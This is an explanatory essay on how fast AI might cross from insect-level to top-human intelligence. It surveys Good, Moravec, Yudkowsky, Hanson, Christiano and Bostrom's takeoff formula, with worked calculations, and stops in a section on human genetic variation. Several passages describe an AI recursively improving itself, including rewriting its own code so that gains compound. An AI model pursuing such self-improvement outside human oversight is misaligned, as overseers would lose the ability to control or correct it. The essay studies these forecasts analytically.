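# How fast AI could cross the range from insect-level to the best human intelligence, and what limits the speed

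## What is being asked, and how the distance could be measured

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often picture intelligence as a line. Rocks are at the bottom, followed by insects, mice, chimpanzees, the least able humans and, at the top of what nature has produced so far, people such as Albert Einstein. The human range is the part from the least able to the most able humans, on one task or across many. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how fast AI would cross it and what would limit the speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew the human range as a sliver of the line in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), but his critics think it is wide.

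The width of the human range matters to forecasters because it determines how much warning people would get. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. In his example, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030. A forecaster who assumes even spacing would expect AI to match the average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050, which leaves a decade to get used to machines of ordinary human ability. If the human range is very narrow, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

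### Three claims about speed

"AI will cross the human range quickly" can mean at least three things, and writers often run them together.

One claim about development is that few years will separate the first AI at insect level, the first at the level of an ordinary person and the first at the level of the best humans. Development time is the calendar time between the first AI system at one level and the first at a higher level. Different teams may build the two systems, and the time includes everything that happens in between, such as new chips, fundraising and failed ideas.

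The training claim is that a single system, if its design is good enough to finish training at human level, will pass through the levels of the insect, the mouse and the ordinary person as it trains. A neural network starts with random settings and can do nothing useful. Training adjusts those settings over weeks or months. Training time is how long one system takes to move from one level to another during this process. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a learning algorithm from a trained model. Even an algorithm that could produce an Einstein can do nothing useful before it has seen any data.

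Training time can therefore be short even when development time is long. Engineers might need seventy years to find a design that then covers the whole scale in three months of training. The two times are the same only if the first design to surpass a mouse can also reach Einstein's level. In that case no intermediate system comes out first, and the world sees AI cross the range in the time one training run takes.

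The self-improvement claim is that AGI, once it exists, would take over AI research, design a better successor and soon surpass the best humans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the claim exact by requiring that AI progress keep accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This condition doesn't depend on the width of the human range, so AI could cross even a wide range in months if the feedback were strong, or take years to cross a narrow one if it were weak.

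The foundation Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016 that AI might seem to "woosh" past most human-level milestones, unless the abilities that matter most for self-improvement arrived last. If AI did woosh past them, the exact definition of "human level" would hardly matter. In the past, human programmers made the improvements that took machines across the human range, and *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the forecasting research project AI Impacts, concedes that this record is less informative about machines that improve themselves.

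Forecasts also set very different start and end points for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from limited to far-reaching abilities. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as reliably beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. The gap between those two levels is far larger than the gap between a competent professional and Einstein, so crossing it may well take longer.

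### Performance, effort and the calendar

AI Impacts distinguishes performance (what a system can do) from development effort (how hard it is to build a machine that does it). Calendar time is a third measure, because it depends on how fast people supply the effort. Yudkowsky measured distance "in the space of brain designs", which is a fourth measure because two brains can have nearly the same design and perform very differently.

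A small improvement in performance can require a lot of effort. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways ability could respond to exponential growth in computing power. If returns diminish strongly, each equal gain in ability takes some multiple of the computation needed for the last one, so ability grows only linearly. If ability instead rises in proportion to computation, it also grows exponentially. They leave open which is closer to the truth.

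The calendar time a step takes depends on both the effort it requires and how fast resources grow. A step that needs a thousand times more computation takes three years if the supply grows tenfold a year, and ten years if it doubles each year.

The usual unit for this kind of effort is effective compute: the amount of computation used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the computation to reach the same result, running it on the old budget counts as three times the effective compute. (Tadepalli uses the phrase for something else, the computing power that runs AI researchers once they exist.) Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth together from three factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient:

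1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, per year. Multiplying factors is equivalent to adding their orders of magnitude, so the same calculation can be written as 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48 ≈ 1.05.

Suppose that some stretch of the scale requires a million times more effective compute, which is six orders of magnitude. At 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, it takes a little under six years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of about 5 times a year in training computation for the largest models and 2 to 6 times in efficiency, for a combined yearly factor of 10 to 30. At the upper figure, the stretch takes about four years. If spending stops growing and only hardware and algorithms improve, the yearly factor in the first calculation falls to 4.5 and the stretch takes about nine years, even though the distance in effort is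 the same.

The efficiency factor is the least certain part of this calculation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs computation C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. The gain can depend on C. A method might greatly reduce the computation needed for an enormous training run but barely reduce it for a small one, so a single yearly multiplier may hold only for runs of a particular size. Estimates also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and calls its own method "quite unreliable". With those two extremes, the DeepMind calculation has effective compute growing by between 0.9 and 3.2 orders of magnitude a year.

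### Does ability have units?

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. The resulting capability is harder to place on a scale, as Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A new model that matches an old one with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient, but giving it the old model's budget would not necessarily make it ten times as capable.

His argument relies on a distinction from the theory of measurement. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race, and any transformation that preserves the order, such as taking logarithms, gives an equally valid scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so one gap can be twice another. The only transformations allowed have the form y = mx + c with m positive, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which is needed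 to say that something has doubled. The claim that the human range is short compares one gap with another, so it needs at least an interval scale, and a bare ranking of mouse, chimpanzee and human cannot support it.

The encephalization quotient shows how much hangs on this. Harry Jerison devised it in the late 1960s to compare brain sizes across animals of very different build. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, gives the formula for mammals:

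EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

An average mammal scores 1. Alexander used scores of 0.5 for the mouse, 2.5 for the chimpanzee and 7.5 for the human, and asked whether the step from mouse to chimpanzee or the step from chimpanzee to human was larger.

| How the step is measured | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Ratio | 5 times | 3 times |
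| Difference of base-10 logarithms | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The chimpanzee is much nearer to the mouse than to us if we measure distance by difference, but nearer to us if we measure it by ratio. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, which changes whether the chimpanzee is nearer to the mouse or to us but keeps the animals in the same order. Alexander did not know which measure to prefer, and he could not have determined it from the numbers.

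The quotient is a crude proxy for intelligence. Cairó puts the human value at 6.54 (which does not change the reversal) and objects that the formula ignores the density of neurons and the thickness and folding of the cortex. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel, which is hard to reconcile with how elephants behave. The quotient also has only one value per species, so it cannot measure the range of intelligence among humans.

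Lewis thinks AI measurement is in much the same position. To infer general ability from a test score, we have to get from the score to whatever the test measures, and from there to the thing people care about. If each step preserves only order, a higher score still suggests a better model, but we can learn little from the size of the gap. For example, an autopilot's value may depend on eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, while in science even a low success rate might be transformative.

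Combining many tests does not remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. The S-shaped curve σ converts the result into a percentage. With α set to 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. The rise from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the rise from 27% to 50%. That ratio depends on the modeller's choice of curve, and a clipped straight line fits the data just as well. Lewis admits that changing the curve would alter only details of the picture. He worries more that people design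 benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

His best example uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes were units of ability, this one upgrade would have added more than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the upgrade added about 1.3. Most people will find the second description more sensible, but that judgment draws on their own sense of ability.

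That sense has some value, as Lewis acknowledges. Anyone can see that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States, though democracy has no natural unit either. It is harder to say whether China is further from Turkey than Turkey is from Norway. The claim that the human range is narrow requires only this sort of judgement, that the gap from the least able human to Einstein is smaller than the gap from the chimpanzee to the least able human. The objection therefore does not make the claim meaningless, but it does mean that no existing instrument can settle the disagreement among informed people about which gap is larger.

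### Comparisons that survive

Measuring progress in years largely avoids the problem of choosing a scale for ability. If people agree on what counts as beginner level and champion level in a game, they can count the years between the first program to reach each. AI Impacts has dated several such crossings. Draughts programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and StarCraft programs took about twenty to go from beginner to high professional level. In the ImageNet image-recognition test, programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. The distance from an untrained to a trained labeller of photographs is not obviously comparable to that from a beginner to a champion, so the contrast between three years and thirty is less informative than it seems.

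Competitive games also allow an interval scale, though its units have no meaning outside the game. An Elo rating measures playing strength so that a given difference in rating always predicts the same chance of winning. A player 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, whether the opponents are novices or masters.

The self-improvement claim can also be assessed without placing Einstein on a scale of intelligence. Tadepalli grants that the level of AI technology "has no natural units" and estimates rates of return instead. The first is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above one, each doubling of effort yields more than enough labour for the next. Tadepalli also requires a similar return on capability, which in his model is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

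Dates for general ability are harder to define than dates for a game, because AI improves unevenly across tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks by the time it reaches the human median on the rest. If so, the year AI "reaches human level" will depend on which tasks a forecaster requires, especially the one AI masters last.

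## 1965 to 2014: the argument that the human range is narrow

The idea that machines would improve themselves beyond human intelligence came before any diagram of the human range. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He judged it "more probable than not" that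 someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth. No one built one in that time, but the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, still credits Good with the basic argument.

Good's explosion starts above the human range, with a machine that already far surpasses the cleverest person, so he didn't need to ask how far apart ordinary people and geniuses are. But his argument depends on the size of each later gain. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later machine does the same. After ten rounds, the latest machine is about 2.6 times as capable as the first. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never get more than about 21% beyond the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably"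 follow, which assumes that the gains don't shrink like this.

### Moravec's ladder of computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec started at the bottom of the scale, with insects. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that machines become more capable at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. To say when computers would match a brain, he needed a conversion between nerve tissue and computing power, and he took it from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

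1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for a human.

A year later, Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* added the animals in between and gave dates for some of them. The housefly's figure comes from the earlier paper, and the last column shows how many times computing power must double to get from each animal to a human.

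| Animal | MIPS | Moravec's date for a comparable robot | Doublings to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 100 | already reached in the 1990s | 19.9 |
| Guppy | 1,000 | within a decade of 1999 | 16.6 |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | 14.3 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | none given | 10.0 |
| Monkey | 5 million | none given | 4.3 |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | 0 |

Computing power at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s. If that had continued, hardware would have gone from mouse level to human level in ten years, and from monkey level to human level in a little over four. Moravec was more cautious and put thirty years between lizard level and human level, which implies about one doubling every 2.1 years.

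Adult brains are all roughly similar in size, so a method that converts brain tissue into MIPS gives Einstein and the least able adult nearly the same number. By that measure, hardware would cross the human range almost at once, but this only reflects the choice to measure by brain size. In Moravec's history of computer chess, by contrast, programs took about forty years to climb from the bottom of human play to the top, and the climb required a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine.

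The ladder also depends on machines gaining abilities when the hardware becomes powerful enough. Moravec's evidence was what he called the big freeze. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the computers that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, and AI made little progress. Once researchers had more computing power, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. This would explain why computers had "barely matched insect mentality" after fifty years, and why he expected the next fifty to go much faster.

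In an earlier forecast, from 1988, he predicted human-level AI by 2010. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki credits him with getting the growth of processing power almost exactly right. Human-level AI still didn't arrive by 2010, so enough computing power was at best one of several things needed.

Moravec also described progress in a second way, which is hard to reconcile with a single ladder of intelligence. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. Computing power rises over this landscape like a flood. On this picture, a machine can be far better than every human at one task and worse than a mouse at another, so its intelligence can't be placed at a single point between an insect's and Einstein's.

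### The Sentience Quotient

Robert Freitas had tried to extend the scale much further in both directions. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article on what alien minds might be like, proposed a "Sentience Quotient" for anything that processes information:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

The quotient is the base-10 logarithm of I/M, where I is the rate at which the brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and handles at least 1,000 bits per second, so I/M is about 10¹³ and the quotient is 13. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram.

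Freitas derived the ends of the scale from physics. The worst brain he could imagine has the mass of the universe and takes the age of the universe to process one bit, which gives −70. Quantum mechanics appears to limit any brain to about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which gives +50. A Venus flytrap scores about +1 and the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, about +9. A computer built from superconducting switches could reach +23.

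On this scale humans are a long way from the top, much as in the picture Yudkowsky later drew. But the quotient can't show that the human range is narrow compared with the gap between humans and other animals, because that gap almost disappears too. Every animal with neurons, from insects to mammals, scores within a few points of humans. A honeybee's brain and a physicist's are roughly equally efficient per kilogram, though the physicist's is far heavier. Freitas said that the quotient gives only a brain's potential, and that a small or badly programmed brain with a high score "could still be very stupid". One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point about the superconducting switch, which scores 23 on its own.

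### Einstein next to the village idiot

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* has no formula. He used the phrase "village idiot" for the bottom of the human range, and his argument has roughly these steps:

1. We deal socially only with other humans, so our everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein.
2. Those two people have the same brain parts (a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus, a cerebellum) and differ genetically by "engine tweaks" at most.
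3. A chimpanzee's brain differs from the village idiot's far more than the village idiot's differs from Einstein's.
4. Minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible.

He concluded that on a scale of intelligence that includes animals and possible machines, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side near the low end, just above the chimpanzee, and the scale extends far above them both.

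He supported the last step partly with human weaknesses. Our ancestors' brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and a brain with trillions of synapses still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers. He found it astonishing that Einstein did physics with such a brain, and took this as a sign of how much better a brain designed for physics could be. The rest of his support was science fiction. He pictured a computer the size of Jupiter at the right of the scale, but admitted that reasoning from such examples is a fallacy.

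Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, saying Hofstadter hadn't grown up imagining planet-sized minds. That doesn't answer the objection, because someone can believe in planet-sized minds and still think Einstein is further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a chimpanzee.

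Readers who discussed the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias gave better reasons for Hofstadter's view. Anna Salamon thought chimpanzees were obviously much further from us than we are from each other in design effort, since the genetic differences took far longer to evolve, but she found this less obvious in terms of what each mind can accomplish. Another reader noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. An argument that places Einstein close to the village idiot because their brains have the same parts would therefore also place him close to a mouse.

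A third reader distinguished two kinds of ability. Nearly everyone learns a language, reads other people's intentions and picks up a culture without much instruction, and chimpanzees are well behind in all of this. But the reader guessed that someone good at deliberate reasoning does more of it in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. By that measure, the human range could be wider than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

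Yudkowsky replied to Salamon that accomplishments are a poor guide to the mind that produces them. He imagined two clones of Einstein with the same education, one locked in an asylum and the other free to publish. Only the second becomes famous, though their minds are alike. He also imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of ability by one standard deviation. He thought the next generation would still have physicists, drawn from people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's and who would now grow up being told they were bright. Both thought experiments give good reason to think that fame and careers exaggerate differences between minds. They don't show how much difference would remain if luck and schooling were equal, which is what he and Hofstadter disagreed about.

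Yudkowsky does not say in the essay how many years AI would need to cross the human range. Readers who took it as a forecast had to assume that the effort of getting from one mind to a smarter one is roughly proportional to the difference between their designs, that developers supply the effort at a steady rate, and that their machines follow something like the path from chimpanzee to human. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made such a forecast in *Superintelligence* (2014). Beside his own version of the diagram, he wrote that building a machine as smart as a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. Alexander's example of a one-day crossing depends on the same assumptions. Yudkowsky revised the claim in 2025.

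### From apes to humans

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued from evolution instead of comparing brain parts. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have almost the same broad anatomy, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex. Natural selection produced these differences in about five million years by blind trial and error. He argued that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, progress should have slowed as our ancestors became cleverer.

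He saw no sign that it did. In his figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He admitted that these species are convenient markers and that nobody knows how much intelligence each step added. But brain size, preserved tools and campfires seemed to him to advance at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

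Population genetics gave him a more exact argument. A mutation that increases its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N individuals, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the time is

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

and 94% of such mutations die out first. With an advantage of 0.03%, the time rises to about 87,500 generations and the chance of success falls to 0.06%. If later improvements to the brain had brought tiny benefits, they would almost never have spread, and the brain would have stopped improving.

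His other argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. A mutation might let the brain do the same thinking on 19% instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain to save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

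Yudkowsky then applied this to engineering. If people took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because anyone who could build the first would already have nearly all the parts of the second. He called human intelligence the icing on a cake that we share with the chimpanzee. He allowed one exception, in which engineers matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks with a machine that worked nothing like it, as chess programs had matched chess players. The remaining distance could then be long, and the fossil record would be little help in estimating it.

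The evidence compares species and doesn't measure differences among people. Applying it to the human range requires inferring that if the whole step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans was easy for evolution, the much smaller difference between two modern humans should be easier still. Yudkowsky added that John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his century, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

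The argument also gives only a ratio of times. Moravec had written that robots would retrace human evolution 10 million times faster than it happened, and at that rate 1.8 million years becomes about two months. Yudkowsky's example supports only the much weaker claim that the second step should take less than the first step's eighty years.

He also discussed a further difficulty. Natural selection probably acted on brains more strongly as our ancestors came to compete with each other by their wits, so a short period could contain a great deal of improvement. He accepted that the difference in design between *Homo erectus* and us might be significant even compared with the difference between a mouse and *Australopithecus*. Elapsed years are therefore a poor measure of how hard the last step was. He still thought the genetics ruled out sharply falling returns, because with such returns natural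 selection would have produced few further improvements.

### Culture and the direction of selection

Robin Hanson, an economist, had disputed this reading of evolution since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated it in the blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agrees that language and culture probably came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear change of architecture. But he thinks the improvements mattered so much because they let people accumulate what others had learned. A chimpanzee works out most of what it knows by itself, while people inherit farming, writing and mathematics, so the moon landing was the work of a very large number of brains over thousands of years.

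If Hanson is right, a slightly better brain design won't produce another leap of the same size, because our ancestors could start accumulating knowledge only once. He expects intelligence to improve the way industry and living things do, through many small advances. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes essentially the same point about concepts and credits Hanson with it. He argues that going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology was a revolution that later refinements to biology can hardly match.

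Hanson's reply also implies that the human range takes up a larger share of the diagram's scale, at least when the scale measures what a single brain can do. If culture accounts for most of what humans achieve and chimpanzees don't, an individual human is closer to an individual chimpanzee than our achievements suggest.

Yudkowsky had already considered this objection. He agreed that the ability to share knowledge was a threshold, but doubted that humans are all the way over it. People can't copy skills directly from one another, but AI systems might be able to, and that might allow thousands of duplicate Einsteins who share every thought. He suggested that humans are perhaps 1% of the way across, though he recognised that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. His answer was that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing did, which is hard to explain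 if the main gain came at the start. I don't think this settles much, since nobody can measure how far across the threshold we are.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* continues Hanson's side of the debate, arguing that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew, then accelerated suddenly when culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned. AI researchers already build on each other's work, so they can't get a comparable jump by starting to preserve learning that used to be lost.

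Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected on different grounds in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends largely on things other than making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection was not mainly favouring those abilities. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three. Similarly, a sprinter who has never swum can improve at swimming very quickly, but we wouldn't conclude that the last stretch of athletic progress is easy.

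AI developers select systems for useful reasoning at every stage. Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early, so an AI somewhat below human level would already be worth a lot of money. Society would then see increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden jump from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI.

One response to Christiano appears in the discussion of *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* The respondent thinks such changes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and asks whether engineers would miss them. If developers overlook a simple and powerful change for years, progress could still jump when somebody finds it. The main question is therefore how thoroughly developers search, and we can't learn that from fossils. Christiano's argument weakens the case for a sudden arrival at human level,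 but it leaves open how far apart the least and most able humans are.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine has the general ability of a representative adult with ordinary tools and sources of information, and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days.

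The formula is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. An example with illustrative numbers shows how it behaves. Human level is I = 1, and the aim is to find how long a system takes to reach I = 8. Optimization power starts at O = 1 and recalcitrance at R = 10, so intelligence at first grows by 0.1 a year.

Suppose first that outside researchers supply all the effort, and that both effort and recalcitrance stay constant. Intelligence then grows in a straight line, I = 1 + t/10, and the system takes 70 years.

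If the system instead does the research itself, effort is proportional to its intelligence and O = I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/10, with the solution I = e^(t/10). Intelligence doubles every 6.9 years and reaches 8 after about 21 years.

But recalcitrance might fall if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or rise if researchers use up the easy ideas. The table gives the years needed to get from 1 to 8 under four assumptions.

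| Recalcitrance | Constant effort | Effort proportional to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 10/I) | 21 years | 8.75 years |
| Constant (R = 10) | 70 years | 21 years |
| Rises with intelligence (R = 10 × I) | 315 years | 70 years |
| Rises with its square (R = 10 × I²) | 1,703 years | 315 years |

Self-improvement shortens the time in every row, but a system that does its own research can still take less than nine years or more than three centuries, depending only on how recalcitrance changes. In the fastest case the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/10), which becomes infinite after ten years, so at least one assumption must fail before then. The initial recalcitrance matters just as much. Lowering it from 10 to 0.1 makes every time in the table a hundred times shorter, and the shortest becomes about a month.

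Lewis's problem with units also applies here, because "constant recalcitrance" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for intelligence. Suppose recalcitrance is constant per unit of I. If we instead count intelligence in doublings, so that going from 1 to 8 is three steps, each step requires twice as large an increase in I as the one before, and recalcitrance per step therefore doubles each time.

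The argument from evolution is in effect an estimate of recalcitrance. If selection pressure was roughly steady and intelligence rose at a steady or increasing rate, recalcitrance was constant or falling. Yudkowsky then imagined a mind that faces the same recalcitrance but supplies its own optimization power, and concluded that it would either get stuck early or accelerate. He quotes Chalmers, who called the central assumption the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

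Hanson and Christiano give reasons to doubt that evolution's recalcitrance carries over to AI research. Yudkowsky also described a case with much worse returns, in which a system's gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it invests. Reinvesting those gains soon adds almost nothing, and the intelligence explosion dies out. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one but did not rule out a slow one.

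Bostrom's fraction has no separate term for the delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it, though this delay can greatly affect the speed of progress. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

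Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer rewriting its own code to waiting for a new chip factory, because rewriting code is faster and small gains compound. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested each time, multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year. He granted that new sensors and laboratory equipment take longer to build than software, and that waiting for them might slow an AI down, as the late neutrons slowed the reactor.

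## 2015 to 2023: what differences between human brains can show

Yudkowsky placed the village idiot next to Einstein on the scale of intelligence mainly because their brains are so alike. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace accepted that the brains are alike but denied that this shows how hard it would be to get an AI from one level to the other. Much of the later argument has been about why people differ in ability, which geneticists and brain researchers also study.

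### Better designs and better copies

Grace's reason was that the cleverest people may have the same design as everyone else, in a copy that works better. She compared people to a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some reach several hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A crawling car may only have a broken fuel tank. It already contains almost all the design work that goes into a fast car, and someone who knows how the cars work can fix it in an afternoon. A hobbyist is building her own car, which is still slower than the slowest in the yard. She notices how alike the rocket cars are and concludes that hers will be racing soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But she still has most of the design work to do, which Grace suggested could take two centuries.

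Dead brains are another example of this. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but when AI became more capable than a dead person years ago, nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

These cases show that two machines can perform equally badly and still need very different amounts of work to improve. Two human brains are so alike that little would have to change to turn one person into the other. We can't infer from this how much would have to change in an AI that scores the same as the less able person, because the AI may not have the human design at all.

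The objection doesn't show that the work is large, though. An AI at the bottom of the human range could resemble either kind of slow car. A half-trained neural network is like the rocket car with the broken tank, since its design is complete and it needs only more training. A network that still performs at that level after training is more like the hobbyist's car, and its developers may need new ideas or far more computing power to improve it. Grace's objection therefore applies mainly to development time. It also doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument from fossils, which compares species whose brains differ in design.

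### Why harmful mutations make people differ

Grace also argued that people would vary widely in intelligence no matter how hard it was to improve the human brain. Every child is born with some new mutations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, because a random change to something that works is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Natural selection removes harmful mutations slowly, since people who carry them have slightly fewer children on average. The harmful mutations that remain are called mutation load, and they make individuals worse than their shared genetic design allows.

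A simple model with invented numbers shows how the stock settles. Suppose each person is born with U new harmful mutations, and each harmful mutation reduces the number of children by a fraction s. The stock stops growing when selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arrive, which happens at

harmful mutations per person = U / s.

If each birth adds one new harmful mutation and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%, people carry 100 of them on average. Because inheritance is random, the number varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about √100 = 10. If each mutation also lowers IQ by one point, this variation alone produces a standard deviation of 10 IQ points, compared with 15 for the whole population, which is set by the definition of the IQ scale.

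This calculation does not depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. People would differ by the same amount whether the next improvement took a week or a thousand years. Grace concluded that we can learn little about that difficulty from the spread of human intelligence, though she allowed that the harm done by a typical mutation might be closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. Her argument requires only that the chance of mutations producing wide variation by themselves is not very low.

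The model also supports the other side, because it implies that a person with no harmful mutations would score 100 points above the average, and nobody comes close to that. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, an essay that builds on Grace's argument, makes a similar point with 100 identical machines, each of which has a different random part broken. Some machines stop, some fail now and then, some slow down, and a few carry on as before because the broken part didn't matter. The essay takes the full human design to be what a person with no broken parts could do, and adds that there aren't really any such people. If so, even Einstein had some broken parts, and engineers who somehow reproduced the design without them would exceed the top of the human range.

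### What geneticists have found

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, an early test of mutation load, examined more than 36,000 rare variants in each of two groups of people. The number of these variants each person carried didn't predict their test scores in childhood or old age. But the count gave harmless variants the same weight as severely harmful ones, and the method missed many rare variants.

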